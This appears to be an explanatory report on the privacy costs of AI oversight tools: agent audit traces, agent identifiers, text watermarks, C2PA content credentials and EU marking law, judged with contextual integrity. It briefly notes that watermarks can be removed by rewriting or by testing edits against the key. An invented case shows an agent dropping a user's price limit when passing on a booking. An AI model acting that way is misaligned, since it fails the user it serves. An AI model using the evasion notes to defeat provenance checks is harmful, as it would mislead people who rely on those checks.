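Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German computer security research institute Fraunhofer SIT, argue that existing logs capture isolated events. A bank's log might show "payment executed" but not what the customer asked for or who passed the instruction on. Their design would connect the request, each handover of authority and the final action.

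No central observer sees the whole process. The user's side records prompts and approvals, and the agent records its actions and any authority it gives to other agents. The outside service records the request as it arrived, which matters because the agent's record of what it sent could be wrong.

Two kinds of number link these records. All records from the same task share a trace identifier. Each record also includes the number of the event that led to it, called its parent, so an auditor can put the records in order and see where the chain branched. In one sample record, agent-42 gives another agent permission to send e-mail for 29 minutes. This record has the same trace identifier as the calendar entry and lists that entry's record as its parent. The agents pass the numbers in headers or tokens as they contact each service.

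Kühlewind and Birkholz add two optional protections against false records. Attestation is signed evidence of where a record came from, and its stronger form also shows what software was running at the time. A transparency log is a register where the operator can add entries but nobody can remove them. Registering a record there makes later tampering detectable. Neither guarantees that the record was accurate when it was created.

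### Finding the fault in a flight booking

Kühlewind and Birkholz use a flight booking to explain why linking records might help consumers. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake, and so does not know whom to ask for a refund.

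They pose this problem but don't work through a solution. The four invented records below, which all carry the same trace identifier, show how a solution could work.

| Record | Written by | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's app | "Cheap flight to Hamburg on Thursday, €150 at most, back the same night. Aisle seat near the toilet. I have an interview at two." | None |
| 2 | User's agent | Asks the agency's agent for an economy return, €150 at most, aisle seat near the toilet | 1 |
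| 3 | Agency's agent | Asks the airline's agent for a return in any cabin, no price limit, aisle seat near the toilet | 2 |
| 4 | Airline's booking system | Receives that request and sells a business-class return for €640, no cancellation | 3 |

An auditor can start from the ticket and work backwards. The airline sold a seat that met the request it received, and that request matches record 3. But record 3 does not match its parent, record 2, because the agency's agent left out the economy cabin and the €150 limit when it contacted the airline. Record 2 matches what the user typed, so the user's own agent passed the instruction on correctly, and the agency is the one to ask for a refund.

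Small changes to these records would change who is at fault. If the price limit were already missing from record 2, the user's agent would be at fault for dropping it. If record 3 had contained a request for an economy seat, the airline's agent would be to blame. A further record might show that the user's agent had asked about the more expensive ticket and that someone had pressed "approve".

The agency might produce its own record, in which the incoming request had no price limit. If both sides had registered their records at the time, the auditor could rule out later tampering but would still have two conflicting accounts. A signature on the request would be better evidence, because the user's agent would have signed the version with the limit and the agency could not produce a signed version without the limit.

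Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. A trace also works only after the fact. In the invented case, a payment service that enforced the €150 limit would have stopped the purchase, so nobody would have had to reconstruct it. The trace would show where the limit disappeared but not why the agency's software dropped it. The draft reports no trial with real bookings, so the benefit is so far supported only by reasoning of this kind.

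### What the same trace reveals about the traveller

The four records also describe a person who is probably looking for a new job, may have a medical condition, will be away from home on Thursday and is willing to pay up to €150. An auditor who obtains all four records learns all of this, although only the price and cabin matter to the dispute.

The agency and the airline each see less, and in this example neither learns about the interview. But the agency learns the traveller's spending limit, and a seller that knows a customer will pay €150 has little reason to offer a seat for €120. The user's agent could instead keep the limit to itself, compare the offers and reject any that cost too much. The records would then no longer show whether the agency had ignored a limit, but the user's agent would clearly be responsible for accepting the price.

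Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge in their privacy section that audit records are by nature rich in information about users and their intentions. They also warn that the identifier needed to join records across services lets someone correlate an agent's activity, "and by extension a User's", wherever the agent goes. Even without the text of the records, the numbers that pass between companies show how large a task is, how its parts relate, and the names or pseudonyms of everyone who took part earlier. They add that "these are not theoretical concerns", since companies that trace requests through their own computer systems already use such data to profile accounts.

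The label user-123, which also appears in the sample calendar records, may be a greater privacy risk than the trace identifier. If the agent uses a new trace identifier for each task, that identifier links the Hamburg flight only to the rest of the Hamburg trip. But if user-123 also appeared in next month's records from a pharmacy, anyone with both sets could match them even though the trace identifiers differed.

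Lowering the level of attribution by one step therefore helps here. If records 2, 3 and 4 identified the three agents but carried no label for the user, the auditor could still find the fault, because the traveller who complains can supply the trace identifier. This would avoid much of the harm and keep the benefit, so for this purpose the conflict between oversight and surveillance comes from a design choice. An investigation into a stolen payment card does have to reach the account holder, but even then only the deployer, not the airline, needs to hold the link between agent and user.

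Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections. A company could replace the chain of names with a meaningless code before a request leaves its systems, and keep the key itself. The public register could hold only a hash of a conversation, although the entry would still show when the interaction took place. Agents could also use a different identifier for each service, but the draft offers this only where nobody needs to correlate the records, so it would not cover the flight case, where somebody does.

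Encryption fits that case better. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting the trace identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The airline would store a code it could not interpret and hand it over if a dispute arose. The agency, the airline and a hotel would each need a differently encrypted copy, because if their codes were identical, they could match their records by comparing them.

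Most of these protections are suggestions for later specifications, and the draft leaves rules on redaction and retention to future guidance. A company could build the linking first and add the privacy protections later, or not at all, so an assessor should examine the version the company plans to run.

### The draft's standing at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz's document is an individual draft dated 7 September 2026. No IETF working group has adopted it, and it is not a formal standard. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless renewed.

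Its supporters want the IETF to take up the work. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May 2026 for a session that could lead to a new working group, and expected about 100 people to attend. The request's document history shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July, but a session on the same subject took place in San Francisco in November.

The IETF's November agenda allotted 10 minutes for Kühlewind to present the architecture, including its privacy and scope. Another 30 minutes were for open discussion of the proposed group's charter, and 10 were for asking the participants questions. Because the agenda is a plan, it doesn't show whether the participants supported a working group or what the IETF decided afterwards.

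Even a favourable show of hands would not have settled the matter. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a different session in July, describe such votes as non-binding and leave consensus to the mailing list. The trace design is best read as a detailed proposal and as evidence that its designers see the privacy problem.

### Who wants agents identified, and for what

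Officials have several reasons to want identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggest that regulators could require agents to disclose that they are not human, as some laws already require of bots, and that governments could use statistics from identifiers to learn how widely agents operate in high-risk settings. A notice or a total count may be enough for these purposes, so an airline, for example, would not need to know whose agent is contacting it.

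Assigning liability requires more information, because whoever decides who should bear the cost needs to know which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, for example when the agent exceeds a travel budget or discloses confidential information. The need to assign liability justifies a trace, but it arises only when something has gone wrong.

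Companies that run websites and other online services want to keep out malicious requests and control the load on their servers. They might also offer a recognised agent a faster way to complete its task. Flanagan notes that a service might also want to recognise agents in order to hinder them, because an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some companies' business models.

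These interests both came up in a debate over Web Bot Auth, an IETF effort to authenticate automated visitors to websites. A bot's operator typically signs a request by attaching a code made with a secret key, and the website checks the code against a public key. If a company signed all its agents' requests with one key, the signature would identify only the provider, but if it gave each customer's agent a separate key, websites could recognise a returning customer.

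Minutes from a meeting in Montréal (IETF, 2025) show that participants disagreed about the aim. Martin Thomson described the problem as one of reputation, which would let websites offer some bots better service. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and proposed the narrower question of how to defend websites against bots that generate heavy traffic, without having to tell one bot from another. Limiting the number of requests might achieve that without an identifier.

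Daniel Gillmor raised a concern about the wider web, using the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. A shop that recognised the bot could block it or show it better prices than ordinary customers get. Identifying agents can therefore weaken one form of oversight while strengthening another.

Asked about scope, David Schinazi said that most cases involved crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. He said the group's charter also covered agents that fetch pages but explicitly excluded the end user. This is somewhat reassuring because the group did not set out to identify people, but websites could still combine a signature with an e-mail address or a delivery address.

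Flanagan objects to that kind of combination. "Identifying the software as an agent needn't result in identifying its user", Flanagan writes, but the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could make the user identifiable. The services might then correlate one person's activities across unrelated parts of life, such as managing an illness, looking for affordable housing and seeking a new contract without telling current clients. Flanagan also argues that an agent's dealings can reveal more than web browsing does. Visits to several airline sites show an interest in flying, while instructions to an agent may show the medical condition that the flight has to accommodate and the job interview that the traveller is hiding from an employer.

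Flanagan is giving a warning and cites no case in which services have misused agent identifiers in this way, but there is strong precedent, since advertisers and data brokers already track people across websites. An agent identifier reveals less about completed bookings, because the airline and hotel already have the traveller's name and e-mail address. It reveals much more about the earlier searches, when the traveller has not given anyone a name. If the same identifier accompanied each search and the final purchase, it would attach the traveller's name to all of them.

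### How long, how many and who

An assessor should first ask how long each label lasts, including the trace identifier, the agent's name, its cryptographic key and any label for the user. The longest-lasting label determines how much activity someone can link together. A trace identifier that changes with every task gives little protection if the key stays the same for a year.

The assessor should then count the services that see each label. If ten services receive the same label, any two can compare records, which makes 45 possible pairs. The count should include companies that only pass requests along and any stored copies, since Kühlewind and Birkholz allow agents to send their audit records to one another instead of to an independent store.

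The assessor should also establish who can join the records, both under the rules and in practice. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an optional search tool that would let auditors retrieve records by task, agent, time or "principal", which in their design usually means the user. A search by task would be enough for the Hamburg dispute, whereas a search by user would return everything that person's agents had recorded. The assessor should therefore ask whether the tool needs to search by user and who could approve such a search. The deployer may also be able to search its own files by user, and the ChatGPT case showed that a court can order a company to hand over records that its users never expected anyone else to read.

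## Establishing what watermarks and content credentials reveal

Watermarks and content credentials stay with a text, picture or film, whereas an agent identifier accompanies a request from one service to another. Strangers can therefore read these marks long after publication. An assessor has to find out whether a mark shows only that AI was involved or can also be traced to a person. Checking a mark can also create a record of who checked it.

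### How a keyed text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each candidate is to come next, and a random number determines which of the likely ones it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "grey" or "overcast" would fit, and few readers would care which. A text watermark leaves a pattern in many small choices like this one.

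Researchers at the University of Maryland published a watermarking scheme in 2023. Claude now uses a newer method, but the older scheme's arithmetic is easy to follow. The explanation below assumes that every token is a whole word.

1. Before each word, the software feeds the previous word and a secret key into a function that splits the vocabulary in half. One half is the "green list". The split looks random, but the same word and key always produce the same one.
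2. The software slightly raises the score of every green word. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is not, "grey" becomes more likely. A word with no good alternative still wins even if it is not green.
3. Later, a detector with the key rebuilds the green list for each position in the finished text and counts the words that fall on it. It needs neither the model nor the user's prompt.

Suppose the text has 200 words. Someone writing without the key would hit the green list about half the time, so the detector expects 100 green words. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green words, the score is

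z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

The count is therefore 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would contain that many green words.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. In a 40-word answer, the same share would be 26 green words, which gives a z of only 1.9. About one unmarked answer in 25 would score at least as high, so a teacher who relied on that score would wrongly accuse some honest pupils.

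### What Claude's watermark changes

The green-list scheme makes the model more likely to choose certain words. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps the model's word probabilities the same and changes only the source of the randomness used to choose each word. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would use a version of this method. It traces the idea behind the method to a 2022 proposal by computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

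As published, SynthID-Text chooses each word in a knockout tournament. The software first draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once, in a draw such as "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". The key and the preceding words then give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for every round. Candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If "overcast" meets "grey" in the first round and scores 1 to its 0, "overcast" advances.

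The scores change with the preceding words, so over a long text "grey" still appears about as often as it would without the watermark. But the winners' scores average more than a half, and a detector with the key can measure the excess. Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, which keeps the moves as varied as before but lets someone who knows pi recognise the game afterwards.

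The watermark can only be added where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry the watermark. Computer code contains less of the watermark for the same reason, and thorough rewriting removes it from any text. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote something. Detecting the watermark shows that Claude probably worked on the text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it.

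### What it would take to identify a user

Claude's mark attributes a text to a provider. A different mark could attribute it to a user by including a number for the account that requested it.

Singling out one of a million users takes about 20 bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The green-list scheme could be adapted to carry these bits by dividing the text into 20 parts and favouring green words in a part to write a 1 or the remaining words to write a 0. If 65% of the words fall on the favoured list, as in the example of 130 out of 200, a detector would read all 20 bits correctly about 98% of the time in a 2,000-word essay, which has 100 words per bit, but only about 2% of the time in a 200-word letter, which has 10. Error-correcting codes could improve on this, but identifying a user always takes more text than detecting whether a watermark is present.

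The deployer could instead give each user a separate key and have the detector try them all. Suppose the detector wrongly matches one text in 100,000 with any given key. Checking a million keys would then give about ten false matches, even for a leaflet written without AI. If a user's agent did write the leaflet, that user would appear on a list with about ten innocent people.

More text would reduce the error. With 400 words and the same 65% share, z rises to 6, a score that about one unmarked text in a billion reaches. Testing each text against a million keys would then produce a false match for about one text in a thousand. Personal marks are therefore workable for essays and reports, but unreliable for short posts.

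They are also more reliable for checking a suspect than for finding one. An investigator who suspects a particular person needs to test only that person's key, with a one in 100,000 risk of a false match. Trying every key and accusing the first person who matches carries a far higher risk of accusing the wrong person.

Anthropic states that nothing in Claude's watermark or its key "would allow anyone to recover any information about the user". The published method is consistent with this. If one key marks everybody's text, the pattern cannot distinguish one user from another. But outsiders do not have the key and cannot confirm that there is only one, so they have to take the company's word for it. A company could also switch to separate keys for different users later without readers noticing. An independent auditor could generate texts from many accounts, check that a single key detects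 them all, and inspect the software that applies it.

Even a watermark that contains no user number can help an official trace the writer of an anonymous leaflet, because it shows which company to approach with a warrant. An assessor who approves a watermark because it doesn't identify the user should therefore also examine the provider's logs.

### The dispute over marking everyone's text

The legal duty to mark AI-generated text comes from European law, but Anthropic marks text for users everywhere. It says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and will continue to evaluate other approaches. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks in early December 2026, including models that customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The mark applies to all text from supported models, and users cannot opt out. Because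 of a technical limitation, text from six older models may lack a reliable mark if developers change certain settings.

Critics objected within days. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, complained that Anthropic had first announced a worldwide, "imperceptible" mark without explaining how it worked. Gruber had guessed that the mark used hidden characters and considered the real method worse, arguing that a writing tool should not give up "an iota of clarity" to embed clues about a text's origin.

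The available tests found no such loss. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini model and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic reports the same result from its internal tests but gives no figures. Average ratings cannot fully resolve Gruber's objection to a tool choosing words for any purpose besides good writing. However, without a watermark, the model would make that choice with a random number, which does not favor clarity either.

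Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* raises a stronger objection when the concern is surveillance. A label that shows only that someone used AI groups non-native English speakers and some disabled people with those who use it to deceive.

The watermark depends on how many of the words Claude chose, not on who supplied the ideas. If a native speaker asks Claude to correct the grammar in a job application, nearly all the words remain the applicant's own, and the mark may be too faint to detect. If another applicant writes in Portuguese and asks Claude for an English translation, Claude chooses every word and the whole application carries the mark. Both applicants supplied the ideas, but only the second looks like someone who let a machine write the application. The mark contains no user number, but the application includes the applicant's name,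 so an employer with a detector could link the mark to a specific person.

Anthropic offers the detector only in a private preview, to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, and to selected companies that must check their own output. It plans to widen access. For now, a university can apply to test a student's essay, but the list does not include individual students who want to contest the result. Restricting an unreliable detector may prevent careless accusations by the public, but it also gives accusers access more often than the people they accuse.

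### What a content credential contains

For pictures and other files, Anthropic uses content credentials instead of a hidden pattern. These credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Camera makers and photo-editing programs also use the standard, so a file with a credential may have been made without AI.

With content credentials, the program that makes or edits a file writes statements about it, such as the tool that created it and any edits. The program calculates a hash of the content, signs the statements and the hash with a secret key, and attaches the signed bundle, called a manifest, to the file. Anyone with suitable software can then recalculate the hash, check the signature and see whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones. If someone has altered the content without updating the manifest, the hashes won't match.

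According to C2PA (2025), checking a content credential establishes only that its information is well formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a trusted signer. The check does not establish that the information is true, so a photographer could sign a false caption and the credential would still pass.

The entries below are invented and describe a short film clip.

| Field | Invented value | Needed to show whether AI was involved? | What else it reveals |
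|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | None | Yes | Little |
| Signer | FrameCut, an editing program | Yes, so that others can judge whether to trust the statement | Which program the maker uses |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 18:05 | No | When the maker was working |
| Place | Coordinates of a factory gate | No | Where the maker was standing |
| Creator | Name and e-mail address | No | Who made the clip |

The last field is optional. An extension to the standard lets a credential record that someone has verified the creator's government identity document, website, employer or social media account. A photographer may want this to claim credit, and a newspaper may want it to check that a picture came from its own reporter. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously.

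Unlike a watermark, a credential is easy to remove, and C2PA does not protect against someone stripping the whole manifest. Its guidance discusses repositories, online stores of manifests where a checking program could find the lost record. That would help a newsroom that receives a picture without its metadata, but it would also mean that a photographer's name may remain in a repository after they remove it from the file. The guidance advises repositories to let creators redact or delete their records, so an assessor should ask whether a repository allows this.

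### The filmmaker whose name travels with the file

In July 2026, WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which examines how these features could be misused. The report, whose lead author is Jacobo Castellanos, combines technical research with seven fictional scenarios about people who try to exploit the system or suffer from its flaws. It traces the harms to misuse by regulators, capture of the system's architecture and faulty implementation. WITNESS says around thirty experts reviewed the work.

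Techdirt quotes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker's distributors require her to use editing software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds these details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened.

This does her no harm for most of the year. Then she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. She does not know there is anything to check before exporting it, so her name goes with the file.

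In this scenario, nobody has to break a code or search a log to identify the filmmaker, who does not use AI. The conflict in her case comes from a default setting that puts her name in the credential. The software could leave her name out and keep most of the credential's value, because her identity adds nothing to the statement that the clip is unaltered footage from a certain program. The scenario does not show that any real program has this default, but an assessor can check a program by exporting a test file from a new account and opening its credential.

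Other scenarios are harder to fix. Suppose a human rights organisation documents war crimes and removes names from its footage, but the files still carry the signature of the tool it uses. In safer regions, the organisation publishes films under its own name with the same signature, so a hostile government can match the two. If only a few groups in the conflict zone use that tool, the signature leads back to the organisation and puts its field staff at risk.

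The time and place of one picture may be harmless, but WITNESS warns that a government could collect hundreds of credentials from a repository and reconstruct an activist photographer's movements over several months. Other scenarios include a local newsroom that hides its part in an investigation behind a foreign partner, and an anonymous video producer whom the credentials expose.

The scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses because each describes how recording a particular field could lead to someone being harmed, but they don't show how often such harm happens. WITNESS still regards provenance (evidence of a file's origin and history) as increasingly necessary, because people dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake. A filmmaker may need a signature to prove that a recording is genuine, even though the same kind of signature puts another filmmaker in danger.

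### Who gets to opt in

In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review for the American research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) found that C2PA metadata can include precise locations and details about creators. The standard allows redaction and makes personal information optional, but a company that builds a product on it can override C2PA's privacy guidance, so the standard is a poor guide to what a particular camera or program does.

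C2PA recognises much of this danger in its documents. Its *Initial Adoption Assessment* includes the possibility that someone will use the data to strengthen surveillance and infer criminal intent from past records. Its *Due Diligence Actions* covers government use of repositories to track content, and laws that force journalists to register their identities. C2PA generally answers that the specifications are open and opt-in, and include features to protect personal information.

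That answer is sound as far as the specification goes, since C2PA cannot force a camera maker to record names and gives it a way to leave them out. It is weaker for the people affected, because a software company can opt in on behalf of its customers, and a distributor can make the software a condition of doing business, as in the filmmaker's case. A government could go further and accept only credentials that contain a verified name. WITNESS points out that this would require no change to the specification, because compulsory identity fields also have legitimate uses.

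European law has already made it harder for AI companies to forgo content credentials. According to IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, the EU's rules for AI-generated files do not name C2PA, but no other technology meets their criteria for signed metadata.

### What European law asks for

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. This duty does not require providers to identify the user.

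As the European Commission outlines it, Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which are artificial images, sound or video that could pass for real people or events. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

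Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, which appeared in June. The European Commission (2026) judged it adequate and counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Code generally calls for images, sound, video and documents to carry both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so a watermark is enough there. Very short text is exempt, but signatories must mark any text longer than 200 tokens, even though the mark may be harder to detect than in a long document.

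The Code of Practice tells signatories to leave out privacy-sensitive information, but only as part of a recommendation. In the Code, "will" marks a duty for signatories and "encouraged" marks a recommendation. Signatories will record whether AI generated or altered a file, and will sign and time-stamp that information. They are encouraged to add more, such as the names of the AI system and its provider, "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If sensitive information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, including it must comply with data protection law, and the Code recommends keeping it in a separate part of the metadata.

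The Code thus addresses private details in a recommendation about optional extras, which says to exclude them. WITNESS (2026) had asked for more in April, when the Code was still a draft. It wanted signatories to leave out personal information by default and to be free to remove it from existing metadata, for instance when the person it describes asked. It argued that people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, and that countries without a law like the GDPR would copy the Code.

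The final text did not adopt either proposal in that form. Signatories are to preserve existing metadata as far as they can, with exceptions for keeping the information accurate, security audits and research. The listed examples do not include a person's request to remove their name. The GDPR still gives people in Europe a right to ask for this, but copying the Code in another country would not give people there the same right.

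By itself, the compulsory time stamp shows only when an AI system produced a file. But a provider that logs the time of every output could use the stamp to narrow the search for the account that generated the file, much as an investigator can compare the minute encoded in printer dots with a print log.

### Recognising text by keeping a copy

The Code also allows a provider to log its system's output and later compare a submitted text with the stored copies, which requires no watermark. This could work on a factual paragraph or a piece of code, where few alternative wordings are available for embedding a watermark. The same log could also become a record of who wrote what.

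Logging is optional under the Code, and a signatory cannot rely on it alone. A provider that uses logging must log only output, respect the protection of journalists' sources and give users control over what it logs and how long it keeps the data. It must delete the logs as soon as they have served their purpose. Under the Code, none of this creates a general commitment to keep prompts or monitor users' interactions.

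These limits remove some of the risk but leave open whether providers record the account behind each output. A provider needs a copy or fingerprint of the output to establish whether its system produced a text, but it does not need the account name. Leaving the name out would keep the benefit and make it much harder to trace a writer. The Code's restriction to output data points toward leaving it out, though the Code does not expressly forbid a reference to the account. The output itself can also identify people. In the invented hospital booking, for example, the agent's reply gave the time of the mother's appointment.

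User control also lets a fraudster who is preparing fake reviews switch logging off, just as a student who wants a few sentences checked for legitimate reasons can. The method will therefore recognise ordinary users' text more reliably than text from people who plan to deceive. A court can also order a provider to keep its logs even if the provider has promised to delete them promptly, as happened to OpenAI.

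### The records that checking creates

Checking where a picture came from may also leave a record of the person checking. Some verification programs contact an outside server to fetch a manifest or find out whether a signing certificate is still valid. The server can record the viewer's IP address, their approximate location, the time and the item they checked. In the passages Techdirt quotes, WITNESS says the C2PA specifications don't require consent or disclosure for this and offer no way to refuse.

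Creators can leave similar records when their software requests a time stamp or sends a manifest to a repository. A journalist might remove all personal metadata from a film and still leave a server record of when they signed it.

Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent and trade mark attorneys, summarises one of the scenarios, in which a viewer is turned down for a role because they verified content that the government considered ideologically unsuitable. The viewer had published nothing and had only checked whether a recording was genuine.

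The Code of Practice addresses part of this problem. If a signatory's detector requires users to upload content, the company must treat the content as private, use it essentially only for detection and delete it immediately afterwards. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. That exception makes sense for a service under attack, but a traffic log can contain the record that WITNESS worries about. The detailed rules on uploads also do not cover a separate company that only answers a request about a certificate.

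The safest way to check content credentials is with a program on the viewer's own computer that uses a stored list of trusted signers. The list may be slightly out of date, but the program can check the file without sending any server information about what the viewer is looking at. Text watermarks are harder to check this way. Anyone who had the key for a scheme like the green list could test altered versions of a text until the mark disappeared, or add the mark to something the model never wrote. Providers therefore have good reason to keep the key secret and run the detector themselves. A reporter who wants to know whether Claude wrote a leaked memo then has to send the memo to Anthropic. The Code encourages detectors that accept a derivative of the content from which nobody can recover the meaning, but only where this is technically feasible.

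## Judging information flows by contextual integrity

Knowing that an identifier links two records does not settle whether anyone should link them. Helen Nissenbaum (2007), who works on information science at Cornell Tech, complained that many philosophical theories of privacy offer little help with real conflicts, so interested parties end up fighting for whichever policy suits them. She developed contextual integrity as a better test.

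### Contexts, norms and five parameters

The theory began with the problem of surveillance in public. Loyalty cards and closed-circuit cameras collect information that people have already shown to someone, so a theory that protects only secrets gives little reason to object to them. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that collecting and sharing information should follow the norms of the context it comes from. The idea builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view that different spheres of life have different standards of justice.

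A context is an area of social life, such as health care, education or employment, with its own roles, activities and purposes. One place can belong to more than one context. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, point out that a teaching hospital belongs to both health care and education, and that a school is also a workplace for its teachers.

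Norms are the written and unwritten rules of a context, and some of them govern who may learn what. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives income as an example. People do not ask colleagues what they earn, but they must report their own income to the tax authority. On this theory, filing a tax return involves no loss of privacy, because the information goes where it should. Privacy therefore means that information flows appropriately, and keeping it secret can be as inappropriate as spreading it.

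Five parameters describe any flow: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle. When a family doctor writes to a memory clinic about a patient, the patient is the subject, the doctor is the sender and the clinic is the recipient. The information type is her symptoms. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, here that the clinic uses the letter to treat her and keeps it confidential. If the doctor sent the same letter to the patient's landlord, only the recipient would change, but the flow would be plainly wrong.

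Transmission principles are the least familiar of the five. Those mentioned in passages from Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, collected by the American research-network group Internet2, include confidentiality, need, compulsion, notice, consent and sale. Kumar and colleagues suggest finding them by completing the sentence "This information flow is fine if". Another principle, reciprocity, explains why a street camera differs from a passer-by, since people in a street can see who is looking at them but not who is watching through the camera.

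### The decision heuristic

The 2010 book turns the theory into a nine-step procedure. To show how the procedure works, Kumar and colleagues applied it to interviews with 54 people about Fitbit fitness trackers.

1. **Describe the practice as flows of information.** The tracker sends measurements to the company's servers, and from there they can travel to doctors and insurers.
2. **Identify the context.** Here it is health care, where people have to provide treatment and also pay for it.
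3. **Identify subjects, senders and recipients.** The wearer is usually the subject, but interviewees pointed out that someone could put the tracker on a child or a dog.
4. **Identify the transmission principles.** The interviews yielded 11, including that the doctor needs the data, that the patient chooses to share them, and that nobody writes them down.
5. **Find the existing norms and the departures from them.** Patients already tell doctors about their exercise when it matters for treatment. Trackers add automatic transfer, much more detail and new recipients.
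6. **Make a first assessment.** Automatic transfer departs from the norm because patients lose the chance to explain the data. One interviewee's tracker had recorded dozens of flights of stairs during a hurricane, because the air pressure kept changing.
7. **Consider the harms and the effects on freedom, power and fairness.** Insurers could charge inactive customers more, and they understand the data far better than their customers do.
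8. **Judge these effects by the purposes of the context.** If higher premiums kept people from getting treatment, the practice would work against health care itself.
9. **Recommend for or against the practice.** Kumar and colleagues advised against sending the data to insurers automatically, and wanted patients to decide whether to share them with a doctor.

In the current version, set out in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, comparing a flow with the norms has three possible results. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), the assessor evaluates the practice, looking first at who gains, who loses and how power shifts between them, then at moral and political values such as autonomy, justice and democracy, and finally at the purposes of the context.

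These evaluations can conflict, as they do in the invented hospital booking. The agent's note that the patient "lives alone, needs transport" helps her get to the clinic, which serves the purpose of health care. But it also reveals to strangers that her home will be empty, and it disregards her autonomy because she never decided to share this information. An assessor could reasonably accept "needs transport" and reject "lives alone", since the driver does not need to know that she lives alone.

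### Why a breach does not settle the matter

Comparing new practices with old norms favours whatever people already do. Nissenbaum accepts this in the book, calling the comparison "inherently conservative". A breach of the old norms is therefore only a prima facie violation, which counts against the new practice until someone shows that the practice is morally better than the old one.

Existing practice starts with this advantage because it often reflects a balance that took a long time to reach. In the book's example, secret ballots protect voters from threats and retaliation while still allowing an accurate count. A new voting machine could easily upset that balance by recording a little more than the old one.

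But the presumption in favor of existing norms can be overcome. Doctors normally keep what patients tell them confidential, yet the law requires them to report certain diseases to public health officials. Nissenbaum argues that this exception supports the values of health care, so defending it doesn't require weighing patients' interests against everyone else's. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google cited privacy when they resisted working with health agencies on tracking the virus. According to Kumar and colleagues, Nissenbaum called their appeal to privacy a "flamboyant smokescreen" because both companies tolerated surveillance elsewhere.

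### A pharmacy, a job site and a data broker

Suppose a user's agent orders an antidepressant from an online pharmacy and applies for an office job through a job site. The agent shows both companies the same identifier. A data broker, which collects and sells information about people, obtains a record from each company and joins them.

| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle | Result |
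|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, through the agent | Pharmacy | User | Name, prescription, identifier | Needed to supply the medicine, and confidential | Conforms |
| User, through the agent | Job site | User | Name, work history, identifier | Volunteered to find a job | Conforms |
| Pharmacy | Broker | User | Antidepressant order and identifier, without the name | Sold for market research, on condition that it identifies nobody | Breach, because the identifier leads to a name |
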